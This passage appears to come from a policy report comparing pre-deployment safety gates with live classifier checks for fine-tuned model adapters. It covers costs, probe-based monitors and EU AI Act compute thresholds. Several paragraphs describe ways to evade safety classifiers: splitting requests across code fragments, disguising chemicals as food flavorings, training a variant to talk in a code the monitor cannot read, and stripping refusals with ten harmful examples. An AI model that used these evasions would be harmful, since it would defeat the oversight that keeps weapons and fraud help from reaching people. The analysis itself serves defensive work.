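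The two companies with documented gates also run checks of this kind. By default, Microsoft filters requests and answers for all the OpenAI models on its cloud except Whisper, which transcribes speech. It blocks content of at least medium severity in the same four categories as its gate, so a variant that helps with fraud could get past both. Microsoft trained and tested these filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Customers can change the settings.

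OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning, and usually loses access if the requests continue for more than seven days. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs further checks. At present, it may restrict users over suspicious biological or chemical activity. These checks may not cover variants of older models such as GPT-4.1.

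For personal adapters, a record of repeated requests helps distinguish one odd question from a sustained attempt to cause harm. A gate tests the adapter before any such record exists. A mistaken block can have severe consequences, though, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

### When live checks cost less than the gate

The gate generates and judges n answers, at a cost of g + j each. For live traffic, the service has to generate the answers anyway, so checking N of them adds only N × j. If both use the same judge, the gate costs more when

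n(g + j) > N × j, or N < n(g + j)/j

With 330 test prompts, and if generating an answer costs as much as judging one, the break-even point is 660 answers. A user who asks ten questions a day reaches it in 66 days. If the service retrains and retests the adapter every month, the user asks about 300 questions between tests, so the gate always costs more.

The break-even point depends on the judge. This table uses the earlier prices for Qwen3-8B and leaves out loading costs.

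| Judge in the gate → check on live traffic | Break-even, in answers (own arithmetic) | At ten questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5 | 356 | 36 days |
| Equal costs for generating and judging | 660 | 66 days |
| Llama Guard 4 → Llama Guard 4 | 806 | 81 days |
| Llama Guard 4 → classifier that adds 1% to the cost of an answer | about 56,000 | 15 years |

For an adapter that answers five questions and is then discarded, live checks use fewer resources than the gate in every row. For a business variant that answers a million questions, the gate uses fewer resources than checking every answer, and the service can easily do both.

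The 1% in the last row is realistic for large models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing used by its classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system had increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic. The researchers then tried three other designs and paid people to attack them.

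| Design (Cunningham and colleagues) | Added computing | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 23% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | about 35% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for about 10% of traffic | about 6% | 9 |
| Activation probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | about 0.9% | lowest of the four |

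(The last three cost figures are the report's own arithmetic from the relative costs in the paper, assuming that the first design costs as much as the earlier system. The rates for the middle two designs rest on only two and five weaknesses.)

The final design flagged 0.05% of live traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found one technique that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The small-then-large design did less well against the best attackers, because experts outside the paid program found such techniques with a lot of effort and automated tools.

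*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A probe handles the clear cases and sends uncertain ones, whose scores fall between two thresholds, to a classifier that needs more compute. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to that classifier and so uses more compute overall.

A service with small adapters can't count on such savings. Anthropic used classifiers built from its smaller Haiku models to protect the much larger Claude Opus 4. Qwen3-8B is already small, and Llama Guard 4 would add about 70% to the cost of each answer (own arithmetic). A probe would be much cheaper, but it relies on the variant's activations, which fine-tuning can change. Without the probes, Anthropic's added cost would rise from about 0.9% to 6%.

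It is also unclear how much a probe adds. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors that read a model's internal states do no better than the model's own behavior at the same false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes performed about as well as small separate classifiers, and that combining the two improved results. Neither result shows whether a probe would catch harmful answers from a variant that no longer refuses harmful requests.

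### What live checks get wrong

A false alarm from a serving-time classifier is less disruptive than one from a gate, because it blocks one answer rather than the whole adapter. At a 0.05% flag rate, someone who asks ten questions a day would lose at most about two harmless answers a year. At the older system's 0.38%, they would lose up to 14 (own arithmetic). But Anthropic's figures cover only weapons topics. A classifier that also covered fraud, harassment and medical advice would probably flag more harmless answers, because the line between acceptable and harmful is less clear on those topics.

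Misses are a bigger concern, especially for variants that someone has trained to evade the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could hide a request in scattered pieces of computer code, or have the model refer to chemicals as food flavorings. These tricks were harder to pull off when the classifier read the request and answer together. They also made the model less capable. In one test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one trick and to 49% under another.

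Fine-tuning might remove that penalty. An attacker can train a variant to converse fluently in a code that its base model can't read, as in the experiments with auditing agents. A classifier built from an ordinary model might not be able to read either side of the conversation. The service could block anything unreadable, but that would also block people who write in a rare language or a private shorthand. An audit of the training data is more likely to find such a code.

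Like the gate's judge, a classifier can miss an answer that looks harmless but is wrong, such as an incorrect dose or a subtle security flaw in code. It can't check anything once an adapter runs on its owner's phone. Within the service, it has to read every conversation, including private ones, whereas a gate with a fixed list doesn't need to read any.

Live checks also weaken the financial case for the gate. If a classifier blocks 95% of a variant's harmful answers, only 5% of the harm remains for the gate to prevent, so the variant's potential harm would have to be 20 times as large to justify the same test (own arithmetic). This holds only if the classifier works equally well on the variants that the gate would catch. If the gate and the classifier have the same gaps, as Microsoft's four shared categories suggest, together they provide less protection than their separate results imply.

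### What EU law requires of small fine-tunes

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

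If the original figure is unknown, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 300,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per weight per token. This is less than one two-millionth of the lower limit, and training a million such adapters would take less than half of that limit (own arithmetic).

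Making a personal adapter therefore doesn't turn a company into a model provider, and the computing rule doesn't require a safety test for each variant. The rule also doesn't depend on how the training changes the model. Training on ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing that would trigger a provider's duties. Other parts of the Act depend on how a system is used, so a company that uses a variant to screen job applicants can have duties however small the adapter is.
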